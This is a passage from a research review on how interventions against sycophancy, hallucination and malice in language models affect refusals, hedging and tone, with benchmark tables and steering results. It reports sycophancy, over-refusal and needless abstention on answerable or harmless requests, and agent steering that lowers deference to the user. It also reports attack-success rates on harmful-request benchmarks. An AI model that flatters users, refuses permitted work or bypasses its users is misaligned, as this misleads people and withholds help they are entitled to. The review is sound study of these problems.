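| Doubao | On | 62.8% | 58.5% | 69.5% | 16.1% | 10.0% | 10.4% |

With reasoning off, DeepSeek and Doubao over-corrected into uncertainty. Whether the user was right or wrong, they gave fewer correct answers and more uncertain ones than when the user had expressed no belief. DeepSeek was somewhat more likely to withhold wrong answers than right ones, though. Its accuracy on the questions it answered with a Yes or No rose from 71% at baseline to between 73% and 75% under the prompt.

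Qwen's results show how easily a reduction in sycophancy could be mistaken for contrarianism. With reasoning on and no anti-sycophancy prompt, Qwen answered 71.0% of questions correctly when the user was right and 56.1% when the user was wrong. The prompt brought these figures to 64.4% and 63.3%, nearly eliminating the user's influence. It also raised the share of wrong answers given to users who were right from 25.7% to 31.3%. Most of that rise came from losing the benefit of the user's hint, since Qwen was wrong on 29.3% of the questions when the user offered no opinion.

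The prompt's wording may explain some of the uncertainty. Only the anti-sycophancy version defined "Uncertain" as the answer to give when confidence is low, the question is ambiguous or reliable information is lacking. That definition could make models more cautious regardless of the instruction about the user. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen became less uncertain under the same wording.

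Uncertainty can also be a symptom of sycophancy. Before Liu and colleagues added the anti-sycophancy prompt, DeepSeek with reasoning off changed 18.4% of its correct answers to Uncertain when the user stated a wrong belief. They suggest that such hedging may resemble the way people soften a disagreement to avoid embarrassing someone. A developer who finds a model hedging more after an intervention therefore needs to check whether it also hedges when no one has expressed a view. If it hedges only when the alternative is contradicting the user, the model may still be too deferential.

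Prompts don't always have this much effect. When Lee told Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, the share of right answers it abandoned fell from 7.9% to 7.3%, and corrections rose from 13.4% to 14.2%. Neither change was distinguishable from noise.

### Coldness of tone

Coldness is a matter of tone, so none of the accuracy tests above would detect it. A model can sound as if it is giving in while keeping its answer. In Lee's experiment with long replies, OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its replies to the objection with a concession such as "You're right", but abandoned only 19.7% of its correct answers. An intervention could in principle remove the empty concessions, the abandoned answers or both.

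Shapira and colleagues provide indirect evidence that reducing deference on facts needn't make a model cold. They told models that either the user or only a private grader would see the answer, and the user's false belief influenced the answer about equally in both cases. If models gave in mainly to please the user, the effect should have been weaker when only the grader would see the answer. Their weight edits, which made models less deferential on facts, also didn't consistently reduce overly positive feedback on a user's work or excessive validation of a user's moral views. This makes sudden coldness less likely, but it also means a model could stop endorsing false claims and still flatter people.

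Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in *Nature* in 2026 that training language models to be warm can reduce their accuracy and increase sycophancy. This doesn't imply that training against sycophancy makes models colder. Warmth training could teach a model both to be friendly and to avoid contradicting people, and training it to contradict people when they are wrong might then leave the friendliness intact. Testing this would require rating the warmth of a model's replies before and after an anti-sycophancy intervention, separately from whether they agree with the user.

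The best-known apparent case of coldness is ChatGPT. In April 2025, OpenAI published an account of an update to GPT-4o that had made the model sycophantic. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users complained that it was colder, and OpenAI soon said that it was making the model warmer. It isn't established that over-correction for sycophancy caused these complaints. GPT-5 was a new model that differed from GPT-4o in many ways besides how it handled agreement. Users were also comparing it with an unusually effusive predecessor, so even a neutral tone could have seemed cold.

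## Whether steering against hallucination or malice makes models refuse or hedge too much

Tang and colleagues ran the main direct test of how preventative steering affects refusals. They report only responses to harmful requests, so it is unknown whether their models also became less willing to help with harmless ones.

### Preventative steering and harmful requests

Tang and colleagues trained three models on hallucinated or sycophantic answers while adding the matching vector at one layer. They raised the coefficient from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25 and tested the models on three safety benchmarks. HarmBench is a set of harmful requests, and its attack success rate is the share that the model fulfilled, as judged by a classifier. StrongREJECT scores answers to harmful requests against a rubric. XSTest contains both safe and unsafe prompts. The study used the unsafe ones, and GPT-4 labeled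 each response as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal.

| Training data and vector | Model | Attack success, no steering | Attack success at 3 | Trait score at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6 |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3 |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0 |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9 |
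| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 14% | 59.8 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-14B | 48% | 48% | 76.4 |

The hallucination vector reduced the models' compliance with harmful requests more than it reduced hallucination. Most of the drop in attack success had happened by a coefficient of 1.25, when every model still scored above 96 for hallucination. StrongREJECT scores also fell. But the effect didn't always grow with the coefficient. Llama's attack success fell to a low of 14.5% at 2.25, then rose.

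Steering with the sycophancy vector moved the safety benchmarks in different directions. Llama complied with more HarmBench requests after steering but with fewer of XSTest's unsafe prompts (8.5% before, about 6.5% after). Qwen2.5-7B's StrongREJECT score fell from 17% to 5%, while its XSTest compliance rose slightly. On Qwen2.5-14B, StrongREJECT fell from 67% to 61% and XSTest compliance rose from 42% to 59%. That 17-point rise in unsafe compliance is large for a safety benchmark, although the paper calls the sycophancy shifts modest.

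*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) reports a similar experiment, which also found no consistent link between sycophancy and refusal. Within a suitable range of doses, preventative steering with a sycophancy vector left models less sycophantic, while subtracting the vector during training left them more so. Neither change came with a consistent change in how often the models refused 296 clearly harmful requests.

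General damage to the model doesn't explain the results of Tang and colleagues. Accuracy on MMLU varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of coefficients, and coherence stayed flat or rose slightly. A developer who checked only those two measures would have missed the change in refusals.

### Restored refusals or added ones

Steering may have preserved refusals that the training data would otherwise have reduced. Before steering, attacks succeeded far more often against models trained on hallucinated answers than against the same models trained on sycophantic ones (61% against 8% for Llama, for example). Tang and colleagues suggest that much of the hallucination vector's effect may come from counteracting this loss of refusals. The hallucinated examples plausibly cause the loss by showing an assistant that always produces an answer, which teaches the model to comply with any request.

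Steering may instead have added a general tendency to refuse, which would lower attack success just as well but also make the model decline harmless requests.

The one-number caricature suggests that both could be true at different coefficients. Suppose the hallucinated examples push the model toward compliance by $D_r$, and each unit of the steering coefficient supplies $r$ of the same push. The weights then learn a shift toward compliance of

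$$w_r = D_r - c\,r$$

Steering could therefore first restore the lost refusals and then add new ones once $c\,r$ exceeds $D_r$. The attack success rate would fall during both stages, so it would not show when the second began.

Finding that point requires knowing how often the original models refused, but the study reports no HarmBench results for them. The closest substitutes are the sycophancy-trained models. With the hallucination vector, Llama's attack success rate never fell below 14.5%, compared with 8.2% after unsteered sycophancy training, so steering probably didn't restore all of Llama's refusals. Both Qwen models ended well below their sycophancy-trained counterparts, at 4.4% against 20% and 6.3% against 48%. Steering may have made them refuse more than the original models did, or sycophancy training may have weakened refusals too.

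XSTest provides some evidence that the Qwen models did not start refusing everything. As their HarmBench and StrongREJECT scores approached zero, compliance with XSTest's clearly unsafe prompts leveled off at roughly 25 to 30% for the smaller model and 37 to 43% for the larger. But the models may still refuse harmless requests more often than they used to.

Each data point in the study also comes from a single training run, with no confidence intervals. The falls of 39 to 85 points in attack success are probably too large to be noise. Smaller effects, such as the rebound on Llama or most of the sycophancy shifts, may not recur in a second run.

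### Why added refusal is plausible

Refusing a dangerous request and admitting ignorance seem to share something inside models, though they look like different behaviors. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) extracted separate directions for declining ambiguous questions, questions beyond the model's knowledge, and harmful requests. To keep the directions from picking up unrelated differences in wording, they built pairs of prompts that differed only in the relevant phrase. For example, one prompt asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and its pair asks who wrote an invented novel.

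In Qwen3-4B, the direction for missing knowledge and the direction for harmful requests had a cosine similarity of 0.19 at the layers where they worked best. Although this overlap is small, subtracting the harmful-request direction at inference time made the model stop admitting that it didn't recognize a film character and invent an actress who had played her. Adding the directions in the middle layers also made the model decline more questions that it should have answered, for all three kinds of question.

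*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found much the same using separate directions for knowledge-based and safety-based refusals. Adding either direction generally made models refuse more of the prompts they otherwise accepted. The effect was strongest in a Llama model and weakest in a Gemma model.

Li and colleagues found that when a model is steered at inference time, the steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction predicts side effects on safety, including changes in how often the model refuses benign prompts.

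These results don't show that preventative steering adds refusals, since none of the vectors was applied during training. But they do make it risky to assume that a lower attack success rate has no side effects. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), refusal rates for harmful and benign prompts rose together as steering toward refusal got stronger. At moderate strengths, some directions kept a useful gap between the two rates, but at high strengths the directions had almost identical effects.

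### What XSTest's safe prompts would show

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes over-refusal as the rejection of benign prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Safety training can cause it by teaching a model to react to incidental wording. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) removed the explicitly harmful words from harmful training examples and kept the rest. In the model's internal activations, benign questions it refused were closer to this remaining text than benign questions it accepted were.

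*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models refuse safe requests that resemble unsafe ones. It has 250 handwritten safe prompts, 25 for each of ten kinds of resemblance. They include asking where to buy a can of coke, how to build a weapon in Minecraft, and how best to gut a fish. Another 200 prompts are lightly edited versions of the safe ones that make them unsafe. Röttger and colleagues added these because a model that complies with everything would get a perfect score on the safe prompts alone. Testing only the unsafe prompts would likewise make a model that refuses everything look perfectly safe.

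In their tests, Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. Mistral-7B fully refused only 0.8% of the safe prompts, but it also complied with even the most unsafe ones. A protective system prompt reduced Mistral-7B's unsafe behavior but raised its full refusals of safe prompts to 9.6%, a side effect that testing only the unsafe prompts would have missed.

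Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, puts numbers on the two readings. Let $H$ be the share of unsafe prompts that the model refuses and $F$ the share of safe ones. Discriminability, which is how well the model tells the two apart, is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that $z(50\%) = 0$ and $z(90\%) \approx 1.28$. Response bias is the model's overall lean toward refusing, and depends on the average of the two terms.

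Suppose a model refuses 90% of unsafe prompts and 10% of safe ones, which gives a $d'$ of about 2.56. An intervention then raises refusals of unsafe prompts to 98%. If only the model's bias toward refusing has changed, $d'$ stays the same and refusals of safe prompts rise to about 31%. If the model has instead become better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones, it could reach the same 98% while still refusing only 10% of safe prompts.

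*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies this distinction to system prompts and reaches the conclusion in its title. Nobody appears to have applied the distinction to preventative steering.

The test would take little extra work, because Tang and colleagues already ran the unsafe half of XSTest. It would compare the original model, the fine-tuned model without steering, and the steered model at each coefficient, on both halves. If steering only preserves refusals, the steered model should refuse safe prompts about as often as the original did. A higher rate would mean that steering has added refusals. The unsteered fine-tuned model can't serve as the only baseline, because hallucination training may have made it comply with almost everything. Steering that exactly restored the original refusal rate would then look like it had added refusals.

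With 250 prompts and a refusal rate near 10%, sampling error is about 4 points either way, so a change as large as Mistral's would be detectable. Several training runs per coefficient would still be needed to separate the effect of steering from ordinary variation between runs.

The test should also include ordinary requests, because a model steered against hallucination might refuse or hedge on obscure topics rather than in response to alarming words, and XSTest wouldn't detect that. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* checks inference-time steering for false refusals using XSTest's safe prompts and 100 general instructions, and the same pairing would work here.

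Training on harmless data would give an even clearer answer. Such data shouldn't erode refusals much, so $D_r$ should be about zero, and steering would have almost no lost refusals to restore. Any rise in refusals of safe prompts would then have to come from the steering. Chen and Arditi already trained models this way, but they measured traits and MMLU, not refusals of safe prompts.

### Abstaining on questions the model can answer

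For hallucination, the more direct worry is needless abstention, where a model says it doesn't know something it does know. A low hallucination rate doesn't rule this out. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions, 99% of them correctly, with one that answers 80%, 90% of them correctly. The first hallucinates on 0.05% of all questions, compared with 8% for the second, but it gives only about 5 right answers per 100 questions, compared with 72.

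Frequent abstention is a sign of over-correction only if the model abstains on questions it would have got right. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge about people, places and other entities, Llama-3.1-8B abstained more often than Gemma-2-9B, but both gave accurate descriptions 38.80% of the time. Because Llama abstained more, it hallucinated on only 30.00% of questions, compared with 58.67% for Gemma.

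Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, measured this for several kinds of training. They sampled ten answers to each question and called the question known if at least seven were right and unknown if at least seven were wrong. They then computed a vector $v$ from the average activations on known questions to those on unknown ones. Their method, CASAL, uses it to set a target for the activations $a(x)$ on each training question $x$:

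$$t(x) = \begin{cases} a(x) + \alpha v & \text{if the question is unknown} \\ a(x) - \alpha v & \text{if it is known} \end{cases}$$

CASAL trains a single layer to hit these targets, so the weights learn to do what steering would have done. The researchers compared it with ordinary fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning). This table shows the results of training on one set of trivia questions and testing on another:

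| Training | Wrongly attempts unknown questions | Refuses known questions | Accuracy on known questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7% | 12.9% | 95.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 23.1% | 29.8% | 80.8% |
| DPO | 18.3% | 22.0% | 87.4% |
| GRPO | 12.8% | 17.3% | 85.2% |
| CASAL | 11.7% | 13.8% | 95.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning over-corrected. It produced more needless refusals than any other method, yet it reduced hallucination the least. CASAL did best on all three measures.

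The figures in the untrained row may be unreliable. The first and last are identical to those the paper gives for a different test set, and another table shows the same model refusing 8.9% of known questions on this test set. Compared with that lower baseline, CASAL also raised refusals somewhat. In a version of the experiment with photographs of food, CASAL raised refusals of known questions from 13.9% to 25.4%, about as much as the other methods did.

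Yang, Qiu and colleagues also tried steering at inference time, which reduced hallucination about as well as CASAL. But when they steered late layers, accuracy on known questions fell from about 90% to about 10%. It isn't clear how much of that drop was due to needless caution, because refusals rose significantly at those layers according to the text, but were only 10 to 15% according to the figure's caption.

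Other work suggests that the loss of right answers can be modest. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B against hallucination. The model rarely abstained before training, but afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of questions in PopQA, the test about obscure people and things. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. It therefore gave about 18 right answers per 100 questions, compared with at most 22 before. Most of the abstentions replaced wrong answers, though the model may also have lost up to a fifth of its right answers. The paper puts the relative loss at under 15%.

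*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports almost no loss of accuracy on answerable questions. Its method, tested on three reasoning models, adds extra guidance and stops the reasoning early on questions that have no answer. In a distilled Llama-8B, correct abstentions on such questions rose from 16.9% to 60.9%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61.9% to 60.9%. The other two models improved by 28 and 53 points on unanswerable questions, and neither lost more than 2.4 points on answerable ones. However, unanswerable questions may be easier for a model to detect than gaps in its own knowledge.

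A simple instruction can also make models refuse too much. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a small test in which GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were told to abstain when they lacked evidence. The instruction eliminated their hallucinations on the test, but the models also declined 10% of the answerable items.

### What this implies for the hallucination vector

The methods that do well give the model some signal for when to abstain. CASAL uses labels for what the model knows and pushes the model in opposite directions on known and unknown questions. Preventative steering adds the same vector to every question, and if the training data are full of invented answers, they don't show the model when to abstain either. A preventatively steered model could still learn to be selective, because its weights may respond differently to familiar and unfamiliar questions, but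 the method does nothing to encourage this.

*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) describes a related problem in reinforcement learning. A model can earn a reward fairly directly by abstaining, but it earns one for answering only if the answer is right. If the training data contain few questions that are hard but answerable, the model drifts toward abstaining. To counter this, the paper adds irrelevant material to answerable questions so that the model learns to answer in less than ideal conditions. Mixing questions the model can answer into the data for preventative steering might help for the same reason, though this is untested.

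No study appears to have measured how often models decline to answer questions they know the answers to after preventative steering. The lost accuracy on new facts in Chen and Arditi's experiment could partly reflect needless caution, but it could equally be a failure to learn. Tang and colleagues' models are unlikely to hedge pervasively, since they still scored 70 or more for hallucination at the highest coefficient. Steering on harmless data is again the better place to look for excessive hedging, because it brought hallucination scores down to about zero.

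A test could sort questions with CASAL's procedure on the original model, then count how often the steered model declines the known ones. The count would have to include abstentions that aren't explicit refusals. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) repeated a published steering intervention on 400 questions about entities that the model didn't know, and abstentions rose from 132 to 316. Only 16 of the 316 were explicit refusals, so a search for phrases like "I can't answer that" would have missed nearly all of them.

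### Malice and moralizing

There is even less evidence on malice, partly because ordinary models already score about zero for it, and a score that low can't show a shift toward the opposite trait. Kaczér and colleagues' models learned harmless skills while steered with a malice vector, so they didn't refuse those tasks wholesale, but they may still have lectured or occasionally refused elsewhere.

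Researchers who steer models at inference time have mostly measured whether steering removes malice, and it often does. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) took models that fine-tuning had made misaligned and steered them along features, internal directions labeled by the kind of text that activates them. Strengthening a feature labeled "Safety consent warning" cut misaligned answers from 20.74% to 2.50% in a Qwen model. Strengthening "Polite uncertainty markers" cut them from 27.50% to 1.25% in Gemma 2, and strengthening "Assistant role-claims" cut them from 22.92% to 1.67% in Llama.

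Those labels describe the habits of an over-cautious assistant. Steering may have made these models less malicious partly by making them warn, hedge and remind users that they are AI systems. We can't tell from the misalignment rates whether this happened, because an answer that only warns about consent isn't misaligned. The interventions did not reduce incoherence.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) includes a few examples of a steered model refusing or hedging. It prompted Gemma 2 27B to play a sadist and steered it toward its default assistant character. The unsteered model expressed delight in other people's pain. The steered model gave a disclaimer about being an AI in one reply and declined to give advice on becoming more sadistic in another. Those are reasonable responses to such prompts, and because the examples were selected, we can't tell from them how often the steered model would respond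 the same way to an ordinary question.

Stronger steering doesn't necessarily make a model moralize, either. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) subtracted a misalignment vector from a misaligned agent. At a coefficient of 1.7, steering at layer 20 gave the best result in the series, a misalignment score of 50.36, but steering at layer 25 raised the score to 69.09. The paper attributes the increase to a loss of coherence.

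Nobody appears to have measured needless refusal or moralizing after preventative steering with a malice vector, even at the high coefficients most likely to produce a preachy model. XSTest's safe prompts would test for needless refusals and catch some of the moralizing. When Röttger and colleagues asked Mistral-7B why black beans should never be president, it objected to mocking the idea of black beans as president. But their labels would count a complete answer followed by a lecture as full compliance, so a judge would have to rate moralizing separately. Matching stock phrases wouldn't be enough even to detect refusals, since *Refusal Steering* (2025) reports that newer models refuse in too many different ways.

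## Whether the opposite of a trait is a single disposition inside the model

People who worry that steering against malice makes a model preachy, or that steering against sycophancy makes it contrarian, assume such a character exists at the other end of the trait direction. If it doesn't, steering too hard can still damage the model, but the damage will be less uniform and harder to predict. Most of the evidence comes from inference-time steering, although two studies examined the changes that fine-tuning makes.

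### What lies beyond the contrast responses

Subtracting one average from another gives a line, and a line has two ends. Let $a$ be the average activations on responses with the trait and $b$ the average on the contrast responses. The line through them is

$$x(t) = b + t\,(a - b)$$

At $t = 1$ the activations match the trait responses, and at $t = 0$ they match the contrast responses. Subtracting the vector from a model that already behaves like the contrast responses moves it to $t = -1$, a region the extraction never sampled. A model there may not behave like a recognizable character.

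The meaning of $b$ also depends on what the contrast responses had in common. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses 200 pairs of sentences for each of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), with one sentence high in the trait and the other low. It reverses the conscientiousness vector to get a careless persona, which is reasonable up to a point because $b$ is an average over careless sentences. *The Assistant Axis* instead extracted vectors for 240 traits by prompting a model to show each trait or to suppress it. A model told not to be dramatic may write ordinary prose, and it is unclear what character, if any, would emerge from steering it even further away from the dramatic responses.

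### Three accounts of an opposite

Suppose a model starts with an amount $s$ of a trait and steering removes an amount $c$. If the trait is one end of a two-ended axis, the model is left with $s - c$, and a negative value means it has the opposite trait. A model steered far enough against sycophancy would then become contrarian on most topics, and more so as $c$ grew, until the steering damaged its writing overall. A vector extracted from contrarian responses should also point in almost exactly the opposite direction to the sycophancy vector.

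A trait might instead be something that is either present or absent. Pirate speech is like this, since it has no obvious opposite. The model is then left with

$$\max(0,\; s - c)$$

so its behavior levels off once the trait is gone, and a larger coefficient only makes the text worse. Sparse autoencoders, a common tool for breaking activations down into simpler features, represent everything this way. They give each feature a strength of zero or more, and *TOPol* (2025) accordingly describes such features as "directions of presence". But the tool's design rules out negative strengths, so this isn't evidence that the model itself works that way.

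The name of a trait might also cover a bundle of behaviors, each with its own direction $u_j$ and weight $w_j$:

$$v = \sum_j w_j\,u_j$$

If the directions are perpendicular, subtracting $c\,v$ leaves $\max(0,\; s_j - c\,w_j)$ of each behavior. Suppose a sycophancy vector has a weight of 0.8 on praise and 0.4 on agreement, and the model starts with 0.8 of each. At $c = 1$, the praise is gone but half of the agreement remains. Someone who asks for feedback on a poem would notice a bigger change than someone who states a fact. Under the bundle account, subtracting the vector should therefore weaken some behaviors more than others, with effects that vary from prompt to prompt.

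*Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025), an early-stage paper, proposes that sycophancy is a combination of the six traits in the HEXACO personality model. If the traits' directions inside the language model aren't perpendicular, subtracting one trait can also remove others. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that subtracting one trait's vector preserves a second trait if the two are unrelated or opposed. If they are mildly aligned, subtraction preserves the second trait only when the subtracted vector has a small coefficient.

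### Steering in both directions

The most direct way to compare the accounts is to steer both ways along the same direction. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) did this at inference time on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for six personas: malice, sycophancy, hallucination, humor, passion and a "loser" persona marked by chronic helplessness. Subtracting a persona's vector made responses more neutral, and coherence began to fall once the researchers steered harder than they needed to suppress the trait. Adding the vector made coherence fall sooner and more steeply. This pattern held for all six personas in both models.

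This is what we would expect if traits are either present or absent. But the models were scored only for the trait and for coherence, so a contrarian model could have looked neutral. The helpless persona would be a good one to check because it has an obvious opposite, overconfidence.

Izawa and colleagues also found that MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at steering strengths where the text had become incoherent.

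*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) covered far more behaviors but steered only toward them. The 50 behaviors, tested on Llama 3.1 8B, included personality traits, forms of misalignment, writing styles and public figures. As the steering coefficient grew, expression of the behavior typically rose, peaked and then fell, while coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout. Steered responses averaged 44.0 for relevance across all trials, compared with about 80 for models prompted to play the part.

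The study used only positive coefficients, from 1 to 20, so it didn't test whether steering with negative ones produces an opposite trait. Its contrast prompts asked for "opposite or neutral behavior", so the negative end of a vector may represent the opposite for some traits and neutral behavior for others. Trait expression rose and then fell as the coefficient increased, which shows that even when a vector points toward behavior that was in the extraction data, larger coefficients don't keep producing more of it. It would be surprising if steering toward an opposite that was never in the data worked better at large coefficients.

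*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* covers 53 traits, including both optimism and somberness, each with its own vector. It also uses no negative coefficients, only values from 0 to 2.5, so the two broadest surveys of steerable traits provide no evidence on what happens when a vector is reversed.

A smaller experiment, in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), did reverse the sign of the steering vector. Weak steering sometimes raised Gemma-2-2B's MMLU accuracy slightly, and some of these gains disappeared or became losses when the vector was reversed. The two directions can therefore have different and sometimes opposite effects, although this experiment measured exam accuracy rather than a character trait.

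### Skeptical roles and sycophancy

If contrarianism were sycophancy in reverse, a vector that makes a model more skeptical should resemble the sycophancy vector with its sign changed. *Playing Devil's Advocate* tests this with ready-made role vectors, each computed as the difference between a model playing the role and the same model as its default assistant. The "critical" roles were Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge. For comparison, the researchers built a sycophancy vector from about 2,000 questions with labeled sycophantic and honest answers, and subtracted it.

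The table shows how inference-time steering changed the models' answers to philosophical questions. The log-odds columns give the change in the model's preference for the answer that matches the user's opinion. The other columns give the percentage-point change in how often it chose that answer. The random vectors had the same strength as the role vectors.

| Vector | Gemma 2 27B: log-odds | Gemma 2 27B: choices | Qwen 3 32B: log-odds | Qwen 3 32B: choices |
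|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (subtracted) | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Random (average of ten) | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

In log-odds, the critical roles achieved on average 68% of the targeted vector's reduction on Gemma and 98% on Qwen. When measured by the answers the models chose, the roles did as well as the targeted vector on Gemma but only about 62% as well on Qwen, mainly because the Judge vector shifted Qwen's log-odds without changing many of its answers.

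The role vectors' cosines with the sycophancy direction were all between −0.17 and 0.17, so they did not reduce sycophancy by reversing that direction. On Gemma, the cosines for the critical roles were zero or slightly positive, which means those vectors had no component away from sycophancy, yet adding them still reduced it. Some of the difference in direction could come from the extraction, since the sycophancy vector comes from activations at the end of the prompt, whereas role vectors come from whole responses. But that can't explain why the critical-role vectors made Gemma less sycophantic.

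Other results also count against a two-ended axis. The study tested "conformist" roles such as Peacekeeper and Collaborator, which should increase sycophancy if skeptical roles reduce it. They raised the log-odds by an average of only 0.03 on Gemma, which had plenty of room to become more sycophantic. Steering toward a role called Contrarian reduced sycophancy on Gemma, but on Qwen the effective setting steered *away* from it and lowered the log-odds by 2.27, more than the targeted vector did.

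Qwen's results call for some caution, because ten random vectors at the same negative coefficient lowered its log-odds by 1.10 on average. Adding any large enough vector may disrupt Qwen's tendency to agree with the user. If so, some of the reduction in sycophancy doesn't reflect a move toward skepticism or any other character.

The study also tested whether the critical roles made Qwen get facts wrong. Users made eight true and eight false claims, and the model gave the correct fact all 16 times with either the Skeptic or the Judge vector. It sometimes sounded contrarian. It told one user "I must respectfully disagree" before explaining that water is a compound, but that user's claim was false. With the Devil's Advocate vector, it was correct 13 times and unclear the other three.

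This suggests that a model can become more skeptical without rejecting true statements, but the test is small. Only eight claims were true, so even if steering had made the model reject 14% of true claims, about the loss Buchan found, there would still be roughly a 30% chance of seeing no errors. The AI reviewer that graded the answers afterwards also knew which vector had produced each one, and many of the saved answers were cut off.

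### Several opposites of sycophancy

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* classifies answers by whether the model agrees with the user and whether the answer is correct, which gives sycophancy three possible opposites. Sycophantic agreement is agreeing with the user and being wrong, so its opposite could be incorrect disagreement (contrarianism), genuine agreement, or correct disagreement. A developer wants the model to agree when the user is right and disagree when the user is wrong, and training it to agree more or less often across the board can't produce that behavior.

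The separation is clearest for praise, which the study treats as a separate behavior. The direction for praising the user was nearly perpendicular to both kinds of agreement at every layer of Qwen3-30B, with cosines below 0.2. Deleting the praise directions from the activations left both kinds of agreement as detectable as before. Deleting the directions for sycophantic agreement made that behavior undetectable but left praise as detectable as before.

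Steering gave similar results. Averaged over the layers of Qwen3-30B, steering along the sycophantic agreement direction changed that behavior by 16.6 percentage points and no other behavior by more than 1.0. Steering was less selective in Llama-3.1-8B, where the praise direction changed praise by 38.8 points and the next most affected behavior by 7.9.

A single sycophancy vector can still shift these separate behaviors together. According to the paper, this is because the difference of averages overlaps with the direction for each behavior when the examples mix several of them. This bundle account implies that the mixture of examples determines what a developer loses by steering backwards. Steering backwards with a vector extracted mostly from flattering feedback should reduce praise the most, while using one extracted from conversations about disputed facts should affect agreement more.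 Two vectors labeled "sycophancy" could therefore have different opposites.

The evidence for separate directions comes mainly from simple arithmetic and factual questions, where the researchers could control agreement and praise independently. Agreement and praise may be more mixed in ordinary conversations, although they also stayed separate in a harder test with multi-turn conversations.

### One agency axis and five directions

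A model's behavior could also show an opposite that doesn't correspond to any single direction in its activations. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, found something like this in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B. The model acted as an agent that could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user for help. Yap extracted vectors for five traits from prompts that called for a lot or a little of each, then added the vectors one at a time during inference across 50 scenarios.

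Without steering, the model mostly asked for help. The next table shows how each vector changed two measures at a multiplier of 2. The values are Cohen's *d*, the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.8 counts as large.

| Vector added | Avoids asking the user | Number of other tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | +0.94 | +1.00 |
| Tool use | +0.68 | +0.62 |
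| Deference | +0.52 | +0.75 |
| Persistence | +1.29 | +0.25 |
| Risk calibration | +1.29 | +0.26 |

All five vectors made the model less likely to ask for help, so adding the deference vector made it less deferential, just as adding the autonomy vector did. Yap concludes that the five traits share one agency axis, running from deferring to the user to acting independently. But the vectors were nearly perpendicular, with cosines no higher than 0.086. The cosine between autonomy and deference was +0.034, whereas it would be close to −1 if they were opposite ends of one axis. Yap extracted those two vectors at different layers, though, so their cosine is hard to interpret.

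The evidence for a single axis is weaker than it appears in the table. A scenario counts as autonomous if the model never asks the user anything, so a model that does nothing gets a perfect score. When Yap added the autonomy vector at a multiplier of 5, the model stopped using tools in every scenario, which would also score as complete autonomy. The persistence and risk vectors had the largest effects on asking but produced no clear increase in other tool calls. They seem to have suppressed the model's usual behavior without replacing it. However, all five vectors raised the share of tool calls that ran code or wrote files, which is some independent evidence for a shared axis.

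The experiment also had no random vectors for comparison. Asking for help made up 78% of the unsteered model's tool calls, and any strong steering vector might disrupt such a dominant behavior, much as random vectors made Qwen 3 32B less sycophantic.

The effect of increasing the steering multiplier doesn't fit a simple axis either. With the autonomy and deference vectors, independent action increased up to a point and then collapsed. With the tool-use vector at a multiplier of 2, the model used no tools in 58% of scenarios, compared with 38% without steering. At 3, it switched to making about three times as many tool calls as the unsteered model, 88% of them web searches. None of the three accounts predicts this jump. All the multipliers were positive, so the study doesn't show whether subtracting the deference vector would make the model more deferential.

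If two traits are opposite ends of one axis, steering toward either should lower the other. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tested many pairs of behaviors in both directions on three models. Among the pairs where both effects were statistically significant, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine between two vectors can't predict such asymmetries, as we saw with the malice and sycophancy vectors.

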